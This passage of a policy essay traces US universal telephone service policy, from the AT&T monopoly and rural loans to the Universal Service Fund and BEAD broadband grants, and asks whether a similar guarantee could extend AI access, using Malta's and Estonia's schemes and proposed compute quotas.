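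The state figures support him only weakly. In Iowa, independents had 84% of telephones in 1907, and 86% of farms had one by 1920. But in Connecticut and Massachusetts, where independents had only 2% and 3%, just over half of farms had telephones. Across all states, the independents' share explains about 13% of the variation in farm telephones, and average farm value explains 29%. Farm incomes were also good in the years before 1920, and the expiry of the patents made equipment cheaper. Competition probably sped up the spread of farm telephones, but a rich state could get telephones to its farms without much competition.

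The older account credits AT&T's monopoly with spreading telephone service. *Telephomania* (2014), a paper on the industry's early history, describes one school of historians who admire AT&T as innovative and socially responsible, and another who accuse it of holding the telephone back. In the admirers' version, regulators and AT&T worked together after the Communications Act of 1934 to keep local service cheap, and about 92% of households had a telephone by the early 1980s. The Act did instruct the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make communication services available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States".

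Mueller answers that regulators did not deliberately use long-distance profits to hold down local rates until the late 1960s. Census Bureau figures show that 78% of households already had a telephone by 1960, so the subsidy can explain only the last part of the rise in telephone ownership. This argument about timing is strong, but it does not show that competing companies would have done as well as the monopoly between 1920 and 1960, when rising incomes would have increased telephone sales under either system.

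### A million farms without their telephones

The monopoly's record looks worst on farms. The sociologist Claude Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987) points out that a million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920. The farm columns below come from USDA and the last column from the Census Bureau.

| Year | All farms | Farms in the North | Farms in the South | Farms in the West | All households |
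|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 38.7% | 61.9% | 19.8% | 32.0% | 35.0% |
| 1930 | 34.0% | 59.5% | 13.7% | 34.7% | 40.9% |
| 1940 | 25.0% | 42.7% | 9.4% | 28.0% | 36.9% |
| 1950 | 38.2% | 61.5% | 16.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| 1959 | 65.0% | 80.8% | 45.3% | 80.7% | 78.3% (1960) |

The last column includes farms, so the gap between farms and towns after 1920 was somewhat wider than these figures suggest.

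The number of farm telephones began falling well before the Depression. Farms lost about 359,000 telephones in the 1920s, more than half of them in the South, which had started with only a quarter of the total. They lost another 612,000 in the 1930s, mostly in the North. In Nebraska, the share of farms with a telephone fell from 72.5% to 43.2% in that decade. Meanwhile, the share of farms with electricity was rising quickly.

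Farmers had put up many of their lines cheaply before the First World War, and the wires and poles were wearing out just as crop prices fell. A University of Michigan case study describes rural telephone equipment deteriorating during the Depression. Radio may also have replaced the evening call that gave the weather and egg prices, and cars made it easier to settle things in person. The Ohio ruling suggests another possible cause, which is that by the time the old lines needed replacing, regulators in some states were refusing permission to the small companies that might have built new ones.

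### Loans for telephone lines

In 1949 Congress let the Rural Electrification Administration lend for telephones at the same 2% interest it charged for power lines. Bell and other private companies fought the bill and called it socialism, according to Prairie Public's *Rural Telephone Administration* (2022). Farmers wrote thousands of letters supporting the bill while it was in the Senate. The first $25 million for telephones was small compared with what the agency had already lent for electricity.

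In some places, people needed a lot of persuading. According to North Dakota Studies' *Telephone*, the agency sent two teams to North Dakota, and their first impression of the prospects was poor. One of the agency's men, named Colburn, got his car stuck in the mud on his way to meet a farmer in Stutsman County and walked four miles to find someone to pull it out.

The Foundation for Rural Service's *History of Rural Telecommunications*, written from the rural telephone industry's point of view, credits the loans with starting a new era of growth. The share of farms with a telephone did rise from 38.2% in 1950 to 65.0% in 1959, but two things make the loans look more important than they were.

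The recovery had started earlier. The share of farms with telephones rose from 25.0% in 1940 to 31.8% in 1945 and 38.2% in 1950, before the loans could have financed much construction. In Indiana, farm telephone service was back at its 1920 level by 1948.

Also, much of the later rise came from farms going out of business. USDA's figures imply about 5.4 million farms in 1950 and 3.7 million in 1959. If the number of farms had stayed the same, the telephones in use in 1959 would have reached only about 45% of them, instead of 65%. The farms that disappeared were probably poorer and less likely to have had a telephone. (The Census Bureau also tightened its definition of a farm in 1959.)

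The loans may still have mattered a lot in particular regions. Between 1950 and 1959, the number of farms with telephones hardly changed in the North but rose by 74% in the South, which had the fewest lines. In North Dakota it rose by about a third, although the state was losing farms. Nobody seems to have compared counties that got telephone loans with similar counties that didn't, as Kitchens and Fishback did for electricity, so it is unknown how much the loans contributed.

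### Who paid under the monopoly

A loan helps a company build a line, but a line with few customers still costs more per customer to run. Under the monopoly, the telephone companies covered part of that cost through cross-subsidy, in two main ways.

One method was to average prices. Imagine a company with 90 customers in town who each cost $20 a month to serve and 10 on farms who each cost $70. The total is $2,500, so the company charges everybody $25. Each town customer pays $5 more than their service costs, and each farm customer pays $45 less.

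This works only while nobody can compete for the town customers. If a rival offers them service at $21 and half of them leave, the original company has 45 town customers and 10 farm customers, who cost $1,600 a month to serve. It now has to charge each of them $29, which drives more town customers away. Eventually the farms pay $70. The telephone industry calls the rival's strategy "cream skimming".

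The companies could also charge more for long-distance calls. A household uses the same wire for local and long-distance calls, and the wire costs the same however many calls it carries. Regulators therefore had to decide how much of the wire's cost to assign to each service, a procedure called *separations*. If a wire costs $30 a month and regulators assign a quarter of that to long distance, local service has to recover only $22.50. If households average 50 minutes of long-distance calls a month, the other $7.50 adds 15 cents to the price of each minute.

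People who made many long-distance calls paid for the lines of people who made few. A small business with customers in another state could pay more towards other people's service than a rich family that made no long-distance calls. The high price also discouraged calls that would have cost the network almost nothing to carry.

New companies began competing for long-distance customers in the 1970s, and they could easily undercut AT&T because its prices included this charge. According to Mueller, this was when AT&T and its allies revived Vail's phrase and gave it its modern meaning, to argue that competition would put telephones out of reach for poor and rural families. The government still broke up AT&T in 1984. *Rural America and the Changing Communication Infrastructure*, part of a 1991 report to Congress, concluded that the old ways of providing rural service were no longer viable.

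### The fund and its formula

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the hidden subsidies with an open charge. Every company that carries calls between states has to pay into what is now the Universal Service Fund, and the FCC decides how to spend the money. The law defines universal service as an "evolving level" of service, so the FCC can add services as technology changes.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the Universal Service Fund's four programmes in *Consumers' Research v. FCC* (2026). Their budgets for the third quarter of 2026 come from the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026).

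| Programme | What it pays for | Budget, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Companies that serve rural and other expensive areas | $1,103 million |
| Schools and Libraries (E-Rate) | Discounts on their communications services | $541 million |
| Lifeline | Usually $9.25 a month off a poor household's bill | $264 million |
| Rural Health Care | Connections for rural clinics and hospitals | $179 million |

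Each quarter the FCC works out a percentage called the *contribution factor*. If *R* is the amount the fund needs and *T* is the industry's revenue from interstate and international service, then

contribution factor = *R* ÷ ((*T* − *R*) × 0.99)

The FCC subtracts *R* because most companies pass the charge on to their customers. The money they collect for the fund counts as revenue, so without the subtraction they would pay a charge on the charge. The 0.99 allows for 1% of bills going unpaid.

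For the third quarter of 2026, *R* was $2.003 billion and *T* was $7.222 billion:

2.003 ÷ ((7.222 − 2.003) × 0.99) = 0.388, or 38.8%

A customer with $20 of interstate charges therefore paid up to $7.76 more for the fund, or about 28% of the combined amount.

The rate reached 42.0% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *Announcements* (2026), the news page of the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), which runs the fund for the FCC. *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the next quarter's rate will be the third record in a row. At 48.3%, the fee on $20 of interstate charges is $9.66, more than Lifeline's usual discount.

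Until the summer of 2026, the rate rose because the revenue it was charged on shrank, not because the fund was spending more. In the last quarter of 2021 the rate was 29.1% on revenue of $9.52 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2021 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2021). These figures imply that the fund needed about $2.13 billion, slightly more than in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue fell by 24% between those two quarters. If it had stayed at its 2021 level, the 38.8% rate would have been about 27%.

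Revenue is shrinking because people make fewer traditional calls and the fund does not collect from internet service. The FCC has also been using up reserves. Without the $125 million of unused money it put towards the schools programme in the third quarter, the rate would already have been 42.2%. Billy Jack Gregg, an analyst who follows the fund, had predicted 42.3%, according to *Inside the Race to Rewrite the USF Before Phone Bills Explode* (Randall, 2026).

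A high rate also encourages companies to sell products that are exempt from the charge, which further shrinks the revenue it applies to. Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, is among those asking Congress to overhaul the funding, and a group of lawmakers is working on it. The obvious remedy is to charge internet service as well. If the revenue subject to the charge doubled and spending stayed the same, the rate would fall from 38.8% to about 16%. But broadband would cost more for everyone, including the households that can barely afford it now.

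### Two rulings on the fund

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, has been asking the courts to strike down the fund. It first argued that the charge is a tax, that Congress had given the FCC far too much freedom to set it, and that the FCC had handed the job to a private company. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments by six votes to three in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) explains that the law tells the FCC to collect "sufficient" money to support universal service, and that the majority read this word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The majority also held that USAC only gives advice and the FCC makes the decisions.

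In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that the maximum means little if the FCC can decide what universal service includes. The majority did not decide whether the law gives the FCC too much freedom over "additional" and "advanced" services, which include some of the help for schools, libraries and clinics.

The group then won on different grounds. On October 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FCC had broken the Government Corporation Control Act by setting up USAC without specific permission from Congress. The court cancelled only the 38.1% rate for the last quarter of 2025, but Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason why the same argument would not work against later rates, which Consumers' Research has already challenged. Companies still have to pay in the meantime. Congress could probably fix this problem with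 a short law authorising USAC, but that would not address the shrinking revenue.

### What the money bought

USAC's administrative budget for the third quarter of 2026 was $66 million, only about 3% of what the programmes planned to spend. Critics worry more about what the telephone companies do with the money. Scott Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, studied the accounts of companies in the High Cost programme in 2011 and estimated that about 59 cents of each subsidy dollar went to general and administrative expenses.

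The 59 cents was not necessarily wasted, because a company with 800 lines needs a manager and an accountant just as one with 80,000 does, so its overheads per line are bound to be higher. But the subsidy does let very small companies stay separate when a merger would save money. For many years it also paid more to companies that spent more, which gave them little reason to economise. The FCC has since moved some of them to fixed payments based on a model of what a network should cost. Law360's *FCC To Vote On Extending Rural Broadband Support Fund* reports a plan to extend that scheme for two years.

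Support per line was once very high in a few places. In 2011 the FCC set a general limit of $250 per line per month, which it later lowered to $200. At that limit, the public still pays $2,400 a year towards a single line. The subsidy goes to the company for serving the area, so the customer could be a poor family or the owner of a large ranch or holiday home.

The economists Ross Eriksson, David Kaserman and John Mayo compared states in the years after the AT&T break-up and found that subsidies targeted at poor households raised telephone subscription more effectively than general ones. In a 2014 study using census records, Daniel Ackerberg and colleagues estimated that Lifeline and a companion discount on installation raised the share of poor households with a telephone by several percentage points.

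Lifeline has also had problems with waste. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could not confirm the eligibility of 36% of the 3.5 million recipients it checked. Some of them may have had proof of eligibility in records the auditors could not see.

### The cost of one more subscriber

Much of any subsidy goes to people who would have bought the service without it. To find out what it costs to bring in somebody new, divide the whole subsidy by only the people it brought in:

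cost per additional subscriber = total subsidy ÷ (subscribers with the subsidy − subscribers without it)

Lifeline, for example, costs about $1.14 billion a year at its budget for the third quarter of 2026, including USAC's expenses. At $9.25 a month per household, the money for discounts alone would cover about 9.5 million households. (The real number is lower because households on tribal lands can get a larger discount.) The apparent cost is therefore about $120 per household per year.

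To go further, one has to know how many of those households would otherwise have no service. Suppose the discount raises subscription among poor households by five percentage points, in line with Ackerberg and colleagues, and a third of poor households claim it. Out of every 100 poor households, 33 get the money and five of them are new subscribers. That is 15% of recipients, or about 1.4 million households:

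$1.14 billion ÷ 1.4 million ≈ $800 a year

The cost per additional subscriber is nearly seven times the apparent cost. It could be higher today, because Ackerberg and colleagues studied a period when most people had only a landline, and now even very poor households usually have a mobile phone. If only 5% of recipients would otherwise go without phone service, the cost per additional subscriber is about $2,400.

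The same calculation gives a worse result for the High Cost programme, which spends about $4.4 billion a year. If 1% of the country's roughly 130 million households would have no service without it, the programme spends about $3,400 a year for each of those households. Nobody knows the true share, but it was probably larger in 1996 than it is now, because satellites now cover the whole country.

Counting subscribers can also make a useful programme look pointless. Most homes in Floyd County presumably had a telephone already, so the fund's spending on the fibre network there may have added hardly any telephone subscribers. But the fibre replaced old copper wire and made the internet much faster. A fair assessment would have to value the better connection, much as Lewis and Severnini used land prices to value electricity.

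Broadband discounts have the same difficulty. From 2021 to 2024 the Affordable Connectivity Program took $30 a month off internet bills, and about 23 million households had signed up when the money ran out. In an FCC survey, 68% of participants said they had inconsistent internet service or none before the program. If all of them count as additional subscribers, each one cost about $530 a year. But those with inconsistent service already had a connection, so the real figure must be higher.

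### Broadband grants and satellites

The largest recent effort uses ordinary tax money instead of the fund. In November 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. The money goes to the states, which choose companies to connect homes that lack fast internet. A home counts as "unserved" if it cannot get at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

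The programme started very slowly. The FCC had to finish new maps of who had service, and then each state had to write a plan, hear disputes about the maps and get federal approval before it could choose companies. In March 2025, more than three years after Congress acted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that the programme had not connected a single person.

In June 2025 his department rewrote the rules. The original rules had favoured fibre, which is expensive to install but lasts for decades. The new rules required states to treat all technologies alike and dropped a number of labour and climate requirements. States also had to hold another round of bidding, even if they had already picked winners, and the cheapest adequate offer would usually win.

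The bids were far lower. By late 2025 the states' plans totalled only about half of the $42.45 billion and covered roughly four million homes and businesses. Most of these still went to fibre, and about a fifth went to satellite companies.

Satellites change the economics of serving sparse areas because they pass over empty land and towns alike. Customers in the same area share the capacity of the satellites overhead, so the service works best where few people live. It therefore suits the last farm on a long road, where a cable would cost the most.

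Satellite service also limits how much a cable is worth to taxpayers. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, charged about $120 a month for its standard home plan in 2025, well below the $200 a month that the FCC will pay towards some rural telephone lines. Prices may fall further. Peter Supino, an analyst at Wolfe Research, said in September 2026 that larger satellites could lead to significant price cuts, and Amazon is still launching a rival network. But satellites wear out after about five years and have to be replaced. Many rural households also cannot afford $120 a month, and a grant towards connecting them does little to reduce that bill.

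The BEAD plans cost about $21 billion for four million places, or roughly $5,000 each. The number of additional subscribers will be smaller than four million. If 60% of the homes sign up and a third of those would have bought a satellite service anyway, only 40% of the homes are additional subscribers, and each costs about $12,500. Spread over 25 years, without interest, that is $500 a year, in the same range as Lifeline's $800 but for a much better service. The comparison assumes that the new networks can cover their running costs without further help.

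Companies have four years to build after they receive a grant, so most of the spending is still to come. The government has to decide what to do with the half of the money that the states' plans did not need. Some states want to use it to help people use the connections, for example through training, while some officials in Washington would rather return it to the Treasury.

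## Whether universal service would work for AI

Congress could promise every household a telephone line because it was clear what a telephone line was. A promise of AI could mean a fast internet connection, a subscription to a capable model, a monthly quota of computing power, or help from a trained person nearby. These would reach different people at very different costs. Malta and Estonia have tried giving people subscriptions, while quotas for the general public are still proposals.

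### Finishing the broadband network

A connection is the easiest of these to define, and the United States already pays for it through the Universal Service Fund and the BEAD grants. Many people still lack one. *Nearly 1 in 7 California households lack high-speed internet access* (Danelski, 2026) reports that about 15% of the state's households are without one, and describes a proposal by Edward Helderop of the University of California, Riverside, for the state to regulate broadband companies like public utilities, with price controls and a duty to serve everyone. Under that plan, the companies' other customers would probably pay for the homes that are expensive to serve.

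Some supporters of the Universal Service Fund now present it as a way to give people access to AI, as in *AI can be a great equalizer, but it remains out of reach*, an opinion article in The Hechinger Report. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, cites a survey in which 71% of small rural broadband companies said that without the fund they would have had to cancel projects planned for 2026. These companies receive money from the fund, which gives them a reason to say this.

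The universal service guarantee is fairly easy to keep up to date, because the law lets the FCC raise the standard as technology changes. But even on optimistic assumptions, connecting everyone in rural areas would close only about four points of the 16.7-point gap in AI use that Microsoft reports.

### A free year of ChatGPT in Malta

In May 2026 Malta began offering its citizens and residents a year of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month in the United States, if they first took a course on AI (Quartz 2026). The course takes about two hours and is open to anyone aged 14 or over, according to the Miami Herald. People who finish it can choose Microsoft 365 Personal instead of ChatGPT Plus.

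The scheme started quickly and then slowed. In the first seven weeks, 15,839 people completed the course, or roughly 2,300 a week, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports a total of about 32,000 by early November, which implies roughly 950 a week after the first seven. About 6% of the population has earned a subscription.

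Nobody outside the government can tell whether this was good value. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) puts the list price of giving everyone a subscription at about $130 million. At that price, subscriptions for 32,000 people would cost $7.7 million, but Malta presumably pays less. Silvio Schembri, the minister in charge, refuses to publish the agreement because it contains commercially sensitive information, though he has offered to show it to an opposition MP in confidence. The government's figures for course completions don't show how many participants used AI before or how much they use it now. Malta is also one of the most densely populated countries in the world, so its experience is of little help in predicting what would happen in sparse places.

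### An app for Estonian schools

Estonia had a different problem. Between 64% and 90% of its pupils already used AI before the state stepped in, mostly through free versions of commercial apps, according to Expertisenetwerk Bèta Onderwijs' *AI Leap Estland* (2025). The worry was that they were using it to avoid thinking.

The country's response, AI Leap, covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers in its first year. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that teachers got training and premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in August 2025, and that pupils got their own app in late January 2026, after lawmakers gave schools a legal basis for using AI in lessons. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app on ChatGPT and designed it to make pupils do the work themselves. A pupil who asks it for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about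 what the essay is for.

By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts. So had 7,700 pupils, but just under half of them used the app each week, fewer than one in five of the pupils it was meant for. About 900 pupils had liked an early version. In a later survey, though, 182 people rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and the share who would discourage others from using it was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share who would recommend it, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on its work with schools. The app competes with a free chatbot that will write a pupil's essay.

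The first year's budget, which also pays for training and research, was €4 million, or about €160 for each pupil and teacher covered. The state provides half, but only as long as private companies provide their share, according to Ülemiste City, a Tallinn business district that donated €3,700. Estonia has since extended the programme to vocational schools, as Eurydice's *Estonia* reports. The original plan, in the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, was to add 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers in 2026. At the same cost per head, that would take another €6.4 million a year.

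No one yet knows whether pupils learn more with AI. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, but OpenAI's November report contained no results on learning. In it, OpenAI tells governments that activated accounts and heavy use are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. Teachers did report saving time with AI, an average of 1.8 hours a week among the 723 who gave an estimate.

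An experiment reported by the OECD (2026) gives a reason to wait for the trial. Pupils in Türkiye did better while they had GPT-4, then 17% worse after researchers took it away.

Schools that were given the same tools used them very differently. For Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in the pupils' programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers in five schools, and was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools is a small sample, but all were in one small country and had the same app and the same offer of training.

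### A monthly quota of computing power

Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, wants Congress to guarantee something closer to raw capacity than a subscription, which is mostly for chatting. AI companies measure use in *tokens*, the snippets of text that a model reads and writes. Under Frazier's "Token Floor", the US Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and every American would get a monthly allocation to use with any certified AI company.

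Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, illustrates the need with an imaginary restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer uses it to reject her claim, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. She has access to AI, but not enough to handle an eviction, an insurance dispute and her accounts in the same week.

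Frazier would pay for the quota with a levy on large AI companies or by redirecting money from the Universal Service Fund. The fund is too small. An allocation of $10 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost $32 billion a year if everyone used it, four times what the fund spends now. Redirecting even part of the fund would take money from the rural networks that people need to reach a chatbot. A levy is more realistic, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed making technology companies pay into a fund to help society adjust to AI (Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*).

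Setting the size of the quota would be harder than paying for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a short answer uses 500 tokens and that a software agent uses two million to sort out a small firm's overdue invoices. A million tokens a month would cover 2,000 short answers, more than most people would want, or half of one invoicing job. A quota that seemed generous when people mainly asked questions would seem small once they handed over whole jobs. If Congress set the quota in dollars instead, the amount of AI it bought would change with AI companies' prices.

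Others have tried to define the guarantee by what it lets people do. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an AI agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. It leaves open how good the agent must be, and whether governments should run their own or subsidise private ones. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes a shared public pool of models and computers, with prices that respond to demand, as on some electricity grids, so that richer users cannot crowd out everyone else when capacity is short.

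A publicly run model would avoid dependence on a private supplier. Brookings' *How public AI can strengthen democracy* compares an "AI Public Option" to public roads and the postal service. Freely downloadable models already exist, but *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that they will not spread access by themselves, because somebody must pay for the computers that run them. The United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found that no AI system had official recognition as a digital public good under the existing standard, which experts are now adapting to cover AI.

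The public computing schemes closest to reality are meant for other users. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes governments providing computing power to organisations that produce public goods. CalCompute, a proposed Californian reserve of computing power, was meant for start-ups, researchers and community groups. A scheme like that would help a laboratory in Blacksburg much more than a plumber in Floyd.

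### Somebody to show people how

Local help is the only one of the four guarantees that directly addresses missing skills. Estonia's State Chancellery has €10 million to train adults through a platform, workshops and 1,000 short online lessons, according to Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026). The programme aims to reach at least 100,000 people, which works out at most €100 each. The contractor must find at least 50 trainers. With only 50, each would have 2,000 people, so most participants would have to learn online or in large groups.

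Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026) reports that Estonia's education ministry has objected that the new AI training portal may duplicate existing ones and cost more. The ministry asks why the state could not extend the platforms it already has. Training does need constant updating, since a lesson on last year's software may be useless, but updating is easier if one organisation does it.

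American proposals are less developed. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on Kansas recommends checking AI systems for problems in rural use, which it calls "rural proofing", but these checks would not give anyone a service. The memo also recommends that the state consult rural residents through local partners they trust and draw up a plan for teaching AI skills to residents, students, frontline workers and public agencies.

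Knowledge at Wharton's *Abraham Lincoln Set Off an Education Revolution in 1862* suggests a modern version of the land-grant colleges, which the states founded with money from the sale of federal land. A tax on companies that profit from the internet would pay for new institutions that teach digital skills. Virginia Tech is a land-grant college, but AI use is low in neighboring Floyd, which suggests that a university helps its own town much more than the surrounding countryside. *From foodbanks to AI banks* suggests that charities could fill the gap instead, much as British public libraries gave people internet access.

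There is little good evidence that such help works. OpenAI's report draws on a survey of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries by the think tank ThinkYoung. Among pupils with no guidance from teachers, 36% had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Schools that offer guidance may differ in other ways, so this does not show that the guidance caused the difference. Nobody seems to have run a trial to test whether training raises AI use in rural areas.

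### What a subsidy costs for each new user

The method for working out the cost of an additional telephone subscriber also applies to AI. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, 160 already use AI, a share close to Microsoft's estimate for rural counties. The government then pays $10 a month towards AI for every user, and the number of users rises to 240.

($10 × 240) ÷ (240 − 160) = $2,400 ÷ 80 = $30 a month

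Each additional user costs $360 a year, three times the apparent cost, because two-thirds of the subsidy goes to people who would have used AI anyway. The $360 figure depends heavily on how many people start using AI because of the subsidy.

| Users after the subsidy | Monthly cost | Additional users | Monthly cost per additional user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $4,000 | 240 | $17 |
| 240 | $2,400 | 80 | $30 |
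| 200 | $2,000 | 40 | $50 |
| 170 | $1,700 | 10 | $170 |

Subsidizing only new users would be much cheaper, but almost anyone could claim never to have used AI. Limiting the subsidy to poor households is easier to enforce and would waste less money, since poorer people are less likely to use AI already.

Subsidies to existing users can also do some good. If 100 of the original 160 used the $10 to move from a free version to a better paid one, 180 people would have benefited, at a cost of about $13 a month each. This matters for a policy meant to deepen use as well as increase adoption.

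Training might bring in new users for less than the subsidy. In the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues, about 40% of non-users lacked knowledge of chatbots or could not use them, and 70% of people who lacked knowledge or skills said help would make a difference. Applied to the 840 non-users in the invented community, those shares give about 240 people. If all of them took a $100 course and a third went on to use AI, the course would add 80 users at a one-time cost of $300 each. The subsidy would cost that much in ten months and would then continue. But the Italian sample was not typical of the population, a course in a sparse county would cost more because of the extra driving, and many people who say they want training never attend.

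### The cost of waiting and the price of the best models

Supporters of a guarantee fear that AI will reach rural areas as slowly as electricity did. Frazier notes that rural Americans waited decades for power and argues that waiting for AI would harm small businesses. Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, said of her country's programme, "We knew that not doing anything, that's the worst option." Lewis and Severnini's research gives some support to the argument against delay, since counties that got power early still had more people and jobs decades later.

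Opponents can reply that a farm without a power line could not use electricity at all, whereas anybody in Floyd with a phone can open a chatbot today. Supporters' best answer is that people still have to wait for the more powerful tools. By the time an agent that can run a firm's paperwork is free, a rival in the city may have had one for years. The evidence so far is that late starters are at only a small disadvantage, but it comes from users of a chatbot, not from firms that have handed part of their work to agents.

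A related fear is that ordinary people will be unable to afford the best models. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for anyone who wants to pay for more computing. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he worries more about centralisation than any other AI risk. In his essay, he imagines that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases unfairly, but that the courts would become fairer if everybody had one.

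An auction could easily spoil that outcome, because a landlord can bid more than a tenant. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Daly replies to Zuckerberg and disputes his claim that an auction would direct computing to whatever people collectively value most. Daly also objects that billions of people would depend on a single company's rules and equipment.

OpenAI proposes a more modest guarantee. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's head of policy, described a "Right to AI" that would give everyone useful free tools but not the most advanced systems. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company repeated the idea in April 2026, writing that participation in the AI economy should not depend on having the most powerful models. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* interprets this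 as close to universal service. Critics doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* notes that the company opposed a 2024 California bill that contained several similar measures, including CalCompute.

A modest baseline is enough for some purposes but not others. If someone in Floyd asks whether a rash needs a doctor, an accurate answer is just as useful to them when richer people have a better model. In a lawsuit, or in competition for plumbing customers, the other side's model matters too, and a fixed baseline would protect people less each year.

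### Free versions, suppliers and cash

The free versions of AI products are a strong argument against a subsidy. Lehane says most of OpenAI's users are on them, and Estonian pupils were already using AI before their government offered them anything. Supporters can answer that a company can cut back its free version whenever it likes. Free versions are a cross-subsidy, paid for by subscribers, advertisers or investors, and a rival that served only paying customers could undercut a company that also served millions for free. Congress could pass a subsidy now that would start only if free versions fell below a set standard. It would cost little until then, and starting a programme from nothing can take a long time, as it did with BEAD.

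Price does not seem to keep most non-users away from AI, since most Europeans who don't use it say they have no need for it. In Malta, a scheme offering a subscription with a list price of $240 a year attracted about one person in 17 over roughly six months. That may be a respectable start for a scheme with a compulsory course, and people who have seen only a weak free chatbot may not be able to judge whether they need a better one. But neither point suggests that a discount alone would bring in many new users. The case for subsidising subscriptions is stronger if the aim is to help existing users do more.

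A guarantee could also tie a country to its supplier. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the risks of Estonia's school programme for AI Leap, the foundation that runs it. The experts warned that a price rise could burden the state budget, a service failure could disrupt teaching, and a foreign company's software might promote values at odds with Estonia's. They also warned that a home-built alternative might be worse and less secure. In Malta, the first free years will end in mid-2027, when participants will have to pay or give up a tool they have grown used to.

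Frazier would let people spend their allocation with any certified company, and Lehane agrees that people should be able to take their data and preferences elsewhere. But certification could shut out small newcomers. Ohio's regulators once refused to let a cheaper telephone company serve a village that wanted it.

Some people would rather give citizens money and let them decide how to spend it. OpenAI's April paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI and other companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested financing such a fund by taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a fund that would pay out 5% of its value each year, in direct payments and other help. If the fund were worth $1 trillion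 and the whole payout went to individuals, each American would get about $147 a year.

Unlike a subscription, cash cannot go out of date, does not favour a supplier, and gives people in Floyd a share of the profits that now go mainly to shareholders. But $147 would not bring the plumber more customers or persuade a trainer to drive out to a sparsely populated county.

### What carries over from the telephone

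The telephone programmes worked best where the FCC could define the service and check whether a home had it. An AI guarantee would need a similar test. AI products change every few months, so instead of naming one, an agency could list tasks, such as explaining a letter from a benefits office or preparing a month's accounts, and require that anyone can get them done reliably for less than a set price. It would have to revise the list and retest the software every year, far more often than the FCC has had to revise its standards.

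A stable source of money matters just as much, and the telephone fund's source is shrinking. A levy on AI companies would initially draw on growing revenue, but it could shrink in the same way if companies moved sales into products that Congress did not anticipate. Customers, including rural ones, would probably pay some of the levy. Malta's one-year subscriptions and Estonia's reliance on donors are both less stable than the telephone fund.

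Other features of the telephone don't apply to AI. Each new subscriber gave everyone else another person to call, which gave city customers some reason to help pay for lines to farms, but a shopkeeper in Richmond gains little when someone in Floyd starts using a chatbot. Telephone subsidies also paid for wires that lasted for decades, while a subsidised AI subscription leaves users with only what they have learned once the payments stop.

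The Universal Service Fund paid rural telephone companies more because remote places cost more to serve. AI companies have no such extra cost, but trainers who teach people to use AI do. An AI counterpart to the fund's High Cost programme would therefore pay for trainers' travel and staff time in sparse counties, and a separate programme based on income would cover subscriptions.

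## What cooperatives could do for AI in sparse areas

Forty clinics that each want a few days of help with AI could form a cooperative and share one person's salary, much as farmers shared the cost of a power line. They would not have to wait for Congress to pay for the help. But the farmers had advantages that the clinics would lack, and some parts of AI are much easier to share than others.

### What made power lines easy to share

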